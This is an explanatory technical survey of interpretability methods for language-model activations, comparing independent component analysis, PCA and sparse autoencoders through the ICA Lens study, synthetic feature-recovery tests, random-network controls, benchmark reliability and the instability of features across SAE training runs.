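*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to apply ICA to language models. Liu and Han collected one million residual-stream activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They also applied ICA to each model's token embeddings.

FastICA often failed on the raw activations. A few tokens have activation vectors far longer than the rest, and these can dominate the averages that the algorithm uses to update its directions. The usual stopping rule makes failure more likely because it requires every component to settle, so a few that keep oscillating are enough to make the algorithm fail on a whole layer.

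Liu and Han's main remedy is to divide each activation vector by its length before whitening. They also accept a layer once 95% of its components have converged, and mark the others as unstable. If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and try again. The table shows how many of GPT-2's 12 layers passed when they tried to extract all 768 components.

| Stopping rule | Raw activations | Divided by length |
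|---|---|---|
| Every component has settled | 2 | 8 |
| At least 95% have settled | 6 | 10 |

Dividing by length also removes the heavy tails that a shared random length would cause, but it makes independent sources dependent. The normalised vector is As/‖x‖, so every source is divided by ‖x‖, which depends on all of them. Comon's theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to the normalised vectors.

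Convergence is also weak evidence that the directions are correct. With only 1,000 activation vectors in 768 dimensions, 9 of the 12 layers still passed the stricter rule after normalisation. That is too few samples to determine 768 directions reliably, and many of the components that settled may point at individual data vectors.

This kind of overfitting is much less of a concern for GPT-2, because with a million vectors the spurious directions would have an excess kurtosis of only about 0.6. Liu and Han list the kurtosis of 50 randomly chosen GPT-2 components, and all but one have an excess kurtosis of at least 3. The median is about 24, roughly that of an on/off feature active on 3.5% of tokens.

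### The kurtosis of ICA and SAE directions

In all three models, projections onto random directions were close to Gaussian. SAE directions had clearly higher kurtosis, and ICA directions had the highest. ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so high kurtosis is expected whenever the algorithm works and is not evidence that it finds features. The SAE result is more informative because the SAE training objective does not include kurtosis.

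The size of the gap between ICA and SAEs is hard to interpret because Liu and Han projected the activations onto a different kind of direction for each method. For ICA, they used the directions used to measure each component, which are designed to cancel the other components. For SAEs, they used the decoder directions, which the SAE adds up to reconstruct an activation. Projecting onto a decoder direction picks up interference from every feature that isn't perpendicular to it.

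In the earlier example of two Laplace features 60 degrees apart, projecting onto the direction that isolates the first feature gives an excess kurtosis of 3. Projecting onto the first feature's own direction gives s₁ + 0.5s₂, which has an excess kurtosis of 2.04. So even if an SAE had learned both features perfectly, its features would look less non-Gaussian than ICA's in this comparison.

### Can people label the components?

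Liu and Han drew 50 components at random from each model, excluding those that had not converged, and tried to describe what activated them. An annotator looked at the top examples, proposed a label, and wrote new prompts to test it. One GPT-2 component, labelled "After", scored −22.7 on the word "after" in a sentence about a puppy running after a ball. Replacing "after" with "through" changed the score to +1.5. The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary, so the annotators labelled whichever side had the strongest example. Another component responded to advice about a video game, but not to a sentence with the same grammar about a dinner.

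Of the 150 components, 142 received a label, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert tested those 127 labels on new prompts and judged 121 supported and six partly supported. Testing labels on new prompts gives stronger evidence than finding a plausible reading of the top examples. But Liu and Han didn't put SAE features, principal components or random directions through the same procedure, so the audit can't show that ICA does better than any of them. The second expert also knew the first label, which makes agreement more likely.

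The individual results provide the wider range of kurtosis that the 2023 correlation lacked. Sorting the 150 components by the kurtosis that Liu and Han report gives a sharp division:

| Excess kurtosis | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or less (10 components) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| More than 1.2 (140 components) | 126 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Of the eight components that nobody could label, six are close to Gaussian and two have excess kurtoses of 11 and 75. FastICA returns as many directions as the user requests, so after finding the clearly non-Gaussian ones, it fills the remaining places with whatever is left. The six may be such leftovers. However, the sample is small, and the annotators were not blind to kurtosis, because their software displayed it next to each component's examples.

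Above that threshold, high kurtosis may mostly indicate that a component is simple. Liu and Han measured how much text a component needs by starting with the token itself and adding the preceding tokens one at a time until the component was again among the 15 strongest, with the same sign. The "After" component has an excess kurtosis of 298 and needs only the token itself. A Gemma component that responds when the text refers back to one of two alternatives has a kurtosis of 9.8 and needs 8.6 tokens on average. Across all components, the rank correlation between kurtosis and the amount of text needed was between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models.

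Kurtosis and interpretability may be linked because components that respond to a single word tend to have both. Such a component is easy to label because the word appears in every top example, and it has high kurtosis because any particular word is rare. Neither property shows that the component matters more to the network than one that depends on a whole paragraph. In the audit, annotators classed 98 of the 150 components as responding to a word, a short phrase or a surface form such as an initial letter. Anyone who ranked directions by kurtosis and studied only the highest-ranked ones would see an even larger share of these components, and might conclude that the model mostly represents vocabulary.

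Some components follow context. In GPT-2, one responds to "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash" in a sentence about a visit to a bank, and stays near zero in a sentence about a library. Liu and Han traced the word "bank" through a paragraph that used it twice for the institution and twice for the edge of a river. No single component separated the two meanings. The riverbank sense appeared as a mixture of components for water, places, and sitting or crouching. The model may represent a riverbank this way, or it may have a more specific feature that ICA missed because it was limited to 768 directions.

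### Probing and editing

Liu and Han used two tests from SAEBench, a suite of benchmarks for SAEs. The first, sparse probing, takes a known category, such as news articles about world affairs, finds the k components that best separate it from other categories, and trains a simple classifier on only those k. If a method has isolated the relevant features, a few components should be enough to identify the category.

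Averaged over eight data sets and two layers per model, ICA came close to large public SAEs and consistently did better than PCA. On one layer of Gemma, Liu and Han could also compare ICA with SAEs restricted to smaller dictionaries, and ICA did better. PCA and ICA components are both linear functions of the same activations, so the difference in their results comes from the choice of axes. This difference is the paper's clearest evidence that the higher-order statistics of activations contain information about meaning that the covariance lacks.

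The near tie with SAEs is harder to interpret. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations whose true features were known. Sparse probing was the most trustworthy score he could check this way, but it soon reached its ceiling. For almost every SAE, probes using 16 components classified the features it was expected to have learned with more than 99% accuracy, although the average cosine between the learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two methods can therefore tie on probing even if one has found much better directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that partly random SAEs come within 3–8% of trained ones when the probe uses five components.

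The second test, targeted probe perturbation, sets the N components most associated with a category to zero and measures how much this harms a classifier for that category, compared with classifiers for the other categories. ICA did better than the SAEs when N was small or moderate, but at large N the SAEs matched and sometimes beat it. Liu and Han attribute this to the difference in size, since removing a few hundred components takes away a large share of an ICA basis but very little of an SAE dictionary with tens of thousands of features.

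ICA's advantage at small N is weak evidence, because the benchmark is least reliable there. Chanin found that with N = 10, the score had a rank correlation of −0.03 with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. The score was also noisy. When he scored the same SAE five times with N = 50, the average was 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. With large N, the score fell as SAEs trained for longer. He advises against using the test, and Liu and Han cite his audit and caution against relying on this score alone. Chanin studied only SAEs, so it isn't known whether the benchmark's faults favour or disadvantage ICA.

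### How far ICA and SAEs agree

If ICA and SAEs both recovered a network's features, many of their directions should coincide. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE decoder direction with the largest absolute cosine. Among the components they had labelled, the median of these cosines was about 0.43 in all three models, and the values ranged from 0.08 to 0.75.

A random direction in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest of 30,000 other random directions, so the typical overlap is well above chance. The ICA and SAE directions are still far from identical. A cosine of 0.43 corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees, so the closest SAE direction accounts for less than a fifth of the ICA direction's squared length.

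ICA components and SAE features with similar directions tended to respond to the same text. Liu and Han took the ICA components with the lowest, median and highest overlap in each model and checked whether the nearest SAE feature was active on each component's top example. The SAE feature was inactive in all three low-overlap cases and active in the other six. Within a sentence, SAE features mostly peaked on one token or a few, while ICA components often rose and fell over a longer stretch.

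ICA and the SAE will disagree somewhat if the features are in superposition. Even when both respond to the same feature, ICA must tilt its direction to keep it perpendicular to the others after whitening. The overlap therefore doesn't show which method's directions are closer to the true features, and the SAE directions may also be wrong.

ICA's hardest limit to overcome is that it can find at most d components. *Future projects*, a list of open questions on the ICA Lens website, suggests trying overcomplete versions of ICA. It also suggests fitting ICA separately to different kinds of text, such as legal documents and computer code, and pooling the results, since each kind may reveal different directions. Pooling could reveal more features, but each fit would still require its directions to be perpendicular in its own whitened data.

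### Why the 2023 and 2026 verdicts differ

Cunningham and colleagues used ICA as a baseline that SAEs should beat, while Liu and Han recommend it as a first tool for examining a model. Their results conflict less than these different uses suggest, since ICA was already the best alternative to the SAE in 2023 and matched it in one layer.

The software probably explains part of the difference. The 2023 comparison used a standard implementation that ran on CPUs and converged slowly. Liu and Han's experience with GPT-2 suggests that such a run on raw activations may leave many components unconverged. The two studies used different models, though, and nobody has rerun the 2023 comparison with the improved method. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because the 2023 comparison used more of it, fitting ICA to about four million residual-stream activations while Liu and Han used one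 million.

The measures also test different things. The automated score depends on how well a description predicts a direction's value on every token, including tokens where the direction is only weakly active. An ICA component has a small positive or negative value on nearly every token, and no short description will predict those values. Liu and Han's annotators only had to explain the strong activations on one side of each component, and they could revise a label after testing it. The attempt in 2023 to correct for weak activations had little effect, so this can't be the whole explanation.

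Automated scores can also change with the scoring procedure. In the preliminary tests on Pythia's residual stream, SAE features scored no better than single coordinates when strongly activating and random fragments were pooled, but better when the two kinds were scored separately. Some coordinates stayed high through whole passages of numbers. A description such as "numeric values" could distinguish those passages from random text but did not explain the variation within them.

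Finally, the studies measured different things. The 2023 study compared methods, and SAEs did better in most layers. The 2026 audit shows that people can label most ICA components, which could be true even if SAE features were easier to label. Repeating the audit on both ICA components and SAE features, with annotators who didn't know which was which, would settle much of the disagreement.

ICA needs no dictionary training, so a researcher can run it on every layer of a new model before deciding where an SAE would be worth training. Liu and Han point out that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

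### What PCA is still good for

PCA is poor at finding individual features, but it reconstructs activations at least as well as any other fixed set of directions of the same size. SAEs reconstruct them better by choosing different directions for each token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the two with 64 coefficients per token, after setting aside the first principal component. The table gives the fraction of variance each method left unexplained. "Adaptive PCA" means choosing the 64 largest principal components separately for each token.

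| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

Choosing components for each token helps PCA, but it still leaves about twice as much unexplained as the SAE. The SAE has many more directions to choose from, so this doesn't show that its individual directions are better.

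PCA is better than an SAE when an analysis must preserve all the information in the activations, because PCA reproduces them exactly if we keep all its components. An SAE's reconstruction has errors, which can make the model's predictions worse. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

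PCA is also useful for preparing data. It whitens the activations for ICA, and its first few components can reveal a single direction that dominates a layer's variance and might distort later analysis. PCA can also find a meaningful direction by itself if the inputs are chosen carefully. If a set of prompts differs mainly in one respect, such as whether the text is in French, most of the variance in the activations may come from that difference, and the first principal component will then lie close to the corresponding direction.

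## Do sparse autoencoders recover the true features?

Standard ICA finds at most one direction per dimension. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn many times more, and its training uses higher-order statistics without computing a cumulant. These directions may still not match the true features. In synthetic tests, where researchers know the true features, some SAEs recover nearly all of them and others almost none. On language models, SAEs with partly random weights score close to trained ones on several standard tests, so a good score on those tests is weak evidence that training has found the right directions.

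### How a sparsity constraint selects directions

Trained on squared error alone, a linear autoencoder uses only the data's covariance. With fewer hidden units than input dimensions, it does best when its decoder columns span the leading principal components. Any columns that span this subspace work equally well, because replacing the decoder D with DM and the encoder W with M⁻¹W gives the same reconstruction for every invertible matrix M. A ReLU doesn't remove this ambiguity. With no sparsity penalty and 2d units, an SAE can copy its d-dimensional input exactly using any set of axes that spans the space, since every number z equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).

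The L1 penalty breaks this tie. Suppose whitened data come from two independent Laplace sources of variance 1, and two perpendicular columns reproduce every point exactly, using coefficients that can be positive or negative. The average sum of absolute coefficients is 1.41 if the columns lie along the source axes and 1.5 if they lie at 45 degrees to them. For two Gaussian sources it is 1.60 at every angle. The variances are the same in all these cases, so the differences must come from the shape of the distribution. The L1 penalty therefore acts as an ICA contrast function, much like log cosh z.

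A limit on the number of active units has a similar effect. Suppose that only one of the two features, at 0 and 60 degrees, is active at a time, and that the dictionary can use only one column per input. Columns along the features then reconstruct the data with zero error. If the columns instead lie along the principal components, at 30 and 120 degrees, even the better one leaves a quarter of each vector's squared length unexplained. With two columns per input, both dictionaries would reconstruct the data perfectly, so reconstruction error would no longer favor the features.

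Sparsity can also justify using more columns than dimensions. In the triangle of three features in a plane, reconstructing every single-feature input with one column at a time requires three columns.

### Why a network's activations might be sparse mixtures

All this helps only if the activations really are sparse mixtures. Klindt and colleagues argue that we should expect this. The variables behind the data are numerous and sparse, because the world contains far more kinds of objects and properties than a layer has dimensions, but any one image or passage contains only a few. A network trained to classify recovers those variables up to a linear map, by the theorem mentioned at the start. Its activations are then a linear compression of sparse variables, and compressed sensing theory gives conditions under which sparse coding can undo the compression.

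The argument is weakest where it applies the theorem to compressed activations. The theorem needs the map from variables to activations to be invertible, but a linear map into fewer dimensions can be invertible only on a restricted set, such as the sparse vectors. The two halves of the argument are each well supported, but combining them is a conjecture. Because nobody knows the true variables, Klindt and colleagues propose measures of interpretability as a substitute for checking the recovered features against them.

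Older work on word vectors gives some empirical support. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2012 intruder-word test by Murphy and colleagues. People spotted the unrelated word 46% of the time when the vectors came from singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, and 92% of the time when they came from a sparse, non-negative code.

### What the best possible dictionary contains

Even a perfectly trained dictionary may not contain the features we had in mind. Assuming the best possible coefficients for each input, Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that every learned feature must meet at a minimum of the dictionary learning loss. These conditions compare the angles between the dictionary's columns with the combinations of features that occur in the data.

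Independent sparse features pass the test whatever the angle between them, because each one covers its full range of strengths while the others are off. Correlated features such as French and Paris also pass if the data include strongly French text that doesn't mention Paris, English text that is all about Paris, and text with neither.

SAEs fail to recover nested features, where one feature never occurs without another. Suppose one direction, a, stands for text in base64 (a way of writing binary data as characters) and a perpendicular direction, b, stands for digits within base64. If both have strength 1, a dictionary with columns a and b reconstructs a base64 digit at a penalty of 2. If we replace b with a column along a + b, that column alone reconstructs the digit exactly, at a penalty of 1.41. The base64 column is then inactive on base64 digits, even though they are base64 text. Bricken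 and colleagues saw something like this when they enlarged their SAEs and a single base64 feature split into several narrower ones. Dorrell argues that the loss function causes such splitting, so it isn't evidence that the network lacks a general base64 feature.

He also shows that wider dictionaries have finer categories, until every distinct direction in the data has its own column. We therefore can't tell from the loss how many features there are.

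These conditions determine which solutions are stable, but not whether training will reach them. Dorrell cites two recent theorems that guarantee recovery. Tang and colleagues' theorem applies to an approximate loss that is valid when the features are sparse enough. Cui and colleagues' theorem requires extreme sparsity and feature directions that are all at least 90 degrees apart. At most 2d directions can be that far apart in d dimensions, or 1,536 in 768 dimensions, so Cui's theorem doesn't cover dictionaries with tens of thousands of features.

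### A test with known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests recovery directly. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and generated data in which each feature switches on independently, with a strength near 1 and an average of 20 features active at once. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 columns and a target of 20 active units to match the data. TopK keeps exactly 20 units active on every input. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch, so some inputs get more active units than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each unit, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

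In one version, every feature had the same activation frequency, 0.625%. In the other, the frequencies ranged from about 0.0003% to 6%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A feature counts as recovered if its cosine similarity with some column is above 0.8.

| SAE | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
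| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

These failures are hard to detect from reconstruction quality. With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance. With varied frequencies, all four explained about 71%, even though TopK found around five times as many features as the others. A dictionary of 3,200 columns in 100 dimensions has so many possible combinations that 20 wrong columns can approximate most vectors fairly well.

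The SAEs missed almost all the rare features. If the 43% of features that TopK recovered are the most common ones, they account for about 99% of all activations, because feature frequencies vary so widely. On the same assumption, the roughly 8% that the other SAEs recovered account for only about 55% of activations. TopK would be missing features active on fewer than about one input in 1,100, and the others would be missing features active on as many as one in 40.

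The test is also hard because it provides only 100 dimensions. By the earlier bound for random dictionaries, recovering the coefficients takes C k ln(n/k) dimensions. Here k ln(n/k) is 20 ln(160), or about 101, so 100 dimensions are enough only if the constant C is below 1. In its synthetic experiments, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* found that recovery began when C was about 2. At that value, SAEs would need about 203 dimensions here, twice as many as the test provides.

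A rough calculation shows why it is so hard to tell which features are active. If an encoder scores each feature by projecting the data onto its direction, interference from the 20 active features has a standard deviation of about 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would then score at least as high as a typical active one, giving twice as many false candidates as active features.

The difficulty of the task doesn't explain the three failures. Learning the directions is easier than reading the coefficients, because errors on individual inputs can average out over many examples. Independent non-Gaussian features are identifiable here in principle, and TopK found nearly all of them when their frequencies were equal. The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features leaves less room for alternative solutions. The limit doesn't fit the data perfectly,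 since the number of active features varies across inputs with a standard deviation of about 4.5. BatchTopK can adapt to this variation and still failed, so the problem may lie more in its training than in what it can represent.

Other results also suggest that poor recovery is due to training settings. The researchers repeated the test with the same settings on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated and nested features. The average cosine between true and learned directions was 0.32 for BatchTopK with 20 active units and 0.49 with 100. For TopK, it was 0.64 and 0.83. Chanin's synthetic SAEs, which averaged 0.56 to 0.79, included BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka models trained on the same benchmark with its recommended settings. He matched the directions slightly differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but it would be wrong to conclude from the low scores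 that these architectures can't learn features.

### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the accuracy an SAE loses by using one learned formula instead of a separate search for each input. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that the gap can't be zero if features outnumber dimensions and two or more features can be active at once.

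The triangle example shows the idea of the proof. If active features are always positive and at most two are active at once, each point of the plane has a unique set of coefficients, so the problem is solvable. Suppose an encoder computes the first feature's coefficient as ReLU(wᵀx + c). When a₁ is active alone with strength 1, the output should be 1, so wᵀa₁ + c = 1. If a₂ is also active, the output should still be 1, so wᵀa₂ must be zero. By the same reasoning, wᵀa₃ must be zero. But a₂ and a₃ span the plane, so w is zero and the encoder gives the same output for every input.

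The obvious choice, w = a₁ and c = 0, is exact when only one feature is active, but when a₁ and a₂ are active together, it gives 0.5 for each instead of 1.

In more dimensions, the argument shows that the encoder would have to respond to each of n features without responding to the others. That requires a matrix of rank n, but a linear map from d dimensions has rank at most d.

The theorem concerns exact recovery of every sparse vector. As O'Neill and colleagues point out, it doesn't rule out accurate recovery of most vectors in typical data. Shi and colleagues describe a case where the gap nearly closes, in which two features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. As the features become sparser, they are hardly ever active together, so a ReLU recovers both with almost no error, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

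O'Neill and colleagues compared SAEs with other methods on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. When the encoders were given the true dictionary, coefficients from one with an extra hidden layer had a nearly 10% higher correlation with the true coefficients than an SAE's did. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, classical sparse coding outperformed the SAE by more than 10%.

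Wrong dictionary directions cause more error than the one-layer encoder does. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, a slow search for the coefficients hardly helped when it used an SAE's dictionary, but it recovered them almost perfectly when it used the true dictionary, for up to 10,000 features.

More data helped the classical method but not the SAE. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and ten active at a time, the average correlation between the classical method's estimated coefficients and the true ones rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 samples. The SAE didn't catch up at any sample size. But the classical method also did poorly on larger problems. With 5,000 features, the columns of its learned dictionary had an average cosine of only about 0.25 with the true directions. Nobody has yet shown that a method can learn accurate dictionaries at the sizes language models seem to require.

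### Random directions on real activations

For a language model, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* replaces the missing answer key with a control. If standard tests reward finding the right directions, an SAE with random directions should do badly on them. The researchers trained SAEs with 73,728 columns on a 2,304-dimensional layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted kinds:

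- The columns stay at their random starting directions and only the encoder learns.
- The columns can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- The encoder's directions stay random, while its thresholds and the columns learn.

They also tried drawing the frozen columns from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the activations. These columns favour the directions in which the data vary most but contain no higher-order information.

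The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active units. The probing columns give the accuracy of sparse probes that use one or five units. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same. The last row gives the smallest difference that Chanin considers reliable between two single scores, based on repeated tests of an SAE from the same layer.

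| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one unit | Probing, five units | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Columns kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen columns, data covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen columns, uniformly random | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder, uniformly random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
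| Smallest reliable difference | – | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.004 |

The paper's headline interpretability scores are 0.87 for the restricted SAEs and 0.90 for the trained ones. The score is the share of 100 passages for which a language model, given a description of the unit, correctly predicted whether the unit was active. The unit was active on half of the passages, so guessing would score 0.5. In the detailed results, the closest match is 0.88, which is from the SAE whose columns could move, not one with frozen columns.

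Freezing columns with the data's covariance removes anything higher-order statistics could have contributed to the columns, but the encoder can still learn roughly 170 million weights from the full distribution of the activations. The descriptions and the probes depend only on which inputs activate a unit, and the encoder determines that. A high score with frozen columns therefore shows that the test is insensitive to the columns, not that the SAE has learned nothing.

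Freezing the encoder removes most of the learned activation patterns, and interpretability then suffers badly. Only about 30% of the units scored above 0.7.

The control with movable columns is weaker than it seems, because the SAE could still have learned a good deal about the true directions. Each column can turn up to 37 degrees from its starting direction, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.8. The researchers calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within that angle of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so exact alignment is practically impossible. But a column that starts at right angles to a feature can turn 37 degrees towards it and reach a cosine of 0.6, which is within the range that fully trained SAEs averaged in Chanin's synthetic tests.

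The result is harder to dismiss under a tighter restriction. If each column must keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, a column that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine of only 0.31 with it. Explained variance fell to 0.69 under this restriction, but one-unit probing still scored 0.64 and editing 0.68. A trained SAE also reached an explained variance of 0.80 while most of its columns were still close to their random starting directions, and its final value was only 0.86. SAEs can evidently do much of their reconstruction before they have found any features.

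Trained SAEs were still better overall. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, they had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons with restricted versions, better one-unit probing in 21 and better editing in 20. On this layer of Gemma, columns with the data's covariance left 43% of the variance unexplained, nearly three times as much as trained columns. The trained columns must have learned structure that a random draw based on the covariance lacks. But the synthetic test showed that better reconstruction doesn't establish that the columns are the true features.

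### Features of random networks

A different control leaves the SAE intact and randomises the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with versions whose weights they had replaced with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance.

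Heap and colleagues then tested whether a language model, given a description of an SAE unit, could tell which tokens activate it. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated trained from random one-layer networks. As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave a trained model a fresh Gaussian vector for every token, so that a repeated word had a different embedding each time. Scores for the SAEs trained on this model were close to chance.

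Linear mixtures offer a simple explanation. If x = As and a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is (WA)s, which has a different mixing matrix but the same sparse sources. A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so an SAE can find a direction for that word and a language model can describe it. In this sense, the SAE may correctly identify the sources even though the network has not learned them.

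The nonlinear parts of a network may add sparse structure of their own. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian data through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the output with fewer active units than they needed for the input. They leave open which of these explanations matters more in random transformers.

The features themselves differed between random and trained networks. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activation was spread across tokens. In random networks, units mostly responded to one token or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if the features there depended more on meaning and context. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference because a unit that detects a single word is easy to describe. ICA components with high kurtosis present the same problem.

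Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing specific to trained networks. They cite work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A useful chess concept such as a fork doesn't correspond to any single token, so a random network has less ready-made structure for an SAE to find.

### Can the benchmarks tell?

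When a random control matches a trained SAE, the test may be too noisy to distinguish them. On Gemma, a control with frozen random columns that had the data's covariance scored 0.03 below the trained SAE on one-unit probing, a gap smaller than Chanin's threshold of 0.035. On five-unit probing the gap was 0.05, more than four times his threshold for that test. His thresholds cover only the noise from repeating a test on the same SAE, so differences between training runs make small gaps even less reliable.

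The editing test separated the SAEs on one layer of Gemma but hardly at all on a later one, where every version, trained or restricted, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. We can therefore learn little about any of them from their scores on the later layer.

In Chanin's check against known features, for categories that depend on a single feature, one-unit probing had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the average cosine between learned and true directions. Spurious correlation removal, which tests whether an SAE can remove an unwanted association such as gender from a profession classifier, did much worse. It scored a perfect dictionary with perfect coefficients below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. This check can't be used on interpretability and editing scores, because they need real text or a real language model. Those are the two tests on which the SAE with movable columns came closest to the trained one.

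When Chanin followed SAEs through training on Gemma, reconstruction error separated them more clearly than any other measure. The most reliable alternative he found was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of five, which reduces the smallest reliable difference for one unit from 0.035 to 0.004. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used the five-data-set version, so repeating its comparison on the larger set would be an easy way to find out how much of the near tie is noise.

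Better dictionaries may also give trained methods a clearer lead. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* applied classical dictionary learning with 16,384 columns to Gemma-2-2B and trained classifiers on the resulting coefficients. Their accuracy averaged 95.8% over eight data sets, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for classifiers that used the raw activations. The classical method beat the SAE on all eight data sets, but its average was only 0.2 percentage points above that of the raw activations.

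## Why do sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations disagree?

Nobody can check an SAE against a language model's true features, so a simple test is to train the same SAE twice on the same activations and compare the results. If the activations determined the features and training always found them, both runs would learn the same features. In practice, two runs of a large SAE often share fewer than half of their units.

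*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that an SAE trained on all the data and one trained on a random fraction converge to the same directions as the data grow, if four conditions hold. The conditions are that both SAEs minimise the same loss, the average loss on the sample approaches its true average, training reaches the minimum, and all minima have the same directions up to order. Two runs that differ only in their random starting weights have the same loss and the same data, so if they disagree, either training stopped short of the minimum or the loss has several minima with different directions.

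### How much two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 units each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired each unit in one SAE with a unit in the other to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the decoder columns and once using the encoder rows. They counted a unit as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

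By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their units. SAEs with 131,000 units trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. On Pythia, the overlap fell with more units or more units active at a time, and rose with longer training. The overlap was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees, so the threshold is lenient, but it is still far above the roughly 0.15 expected by chance in a dictionary of this size.

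Training a few more SAEs doesn't find all the remaining units. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the units in a typical one had no partner in any of the other eight. Units without partners were harder to explain on average, but some had very good explanations. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The closest unit in the other SAE had an almost unrelated direction and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Training only the other SAE would have given no sign that the citation unit was missing.

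### Which units fail to reappear

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 units, with 64 active at a time. The SAEs differed only in their starting weights. For each unit in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a column whose cosine similarity to that unit's column was at least 0.7.

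The average reappearance rate was about 75%, but few units were near the average. About 52% were stable (they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs), and about 10% were unstable (they reappeared in at most 5%). The 75% is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42% because it comes from a different model and a smaller dictionary and does not account for the encoder.

Unstable units were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. This fits the earlier finding that SAEs tend to miss rare features. But rarity can't fully explain the disagreement, because Paulo and Belrose found many unshared units that were active more often than the shared ones.

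Stable and unstable units also responded to different things. Automated descriptions mentioned a substring for 39% of unstable units and 11% of stable units. Descriptions of stable units were much more likely to mention a phrase. For example, one unstable unit responded to "Tro" at the start of a word, while one stable unit responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 units as stable or unstable from the descriptions alone.

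Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the units matter by setting a random sample of them to zero. They removed four unstable units for every stable one, which more than compensates for unstable units being active less often. Removing the unstable units still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions than removing the stable ones. A typical unstable unit therefore has little effect on average, though an average over all tokens can hide a large effect on the few tokens where a rare unit is active.

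The type of SAE makes a considerable difference:

| SAE type | Active units | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
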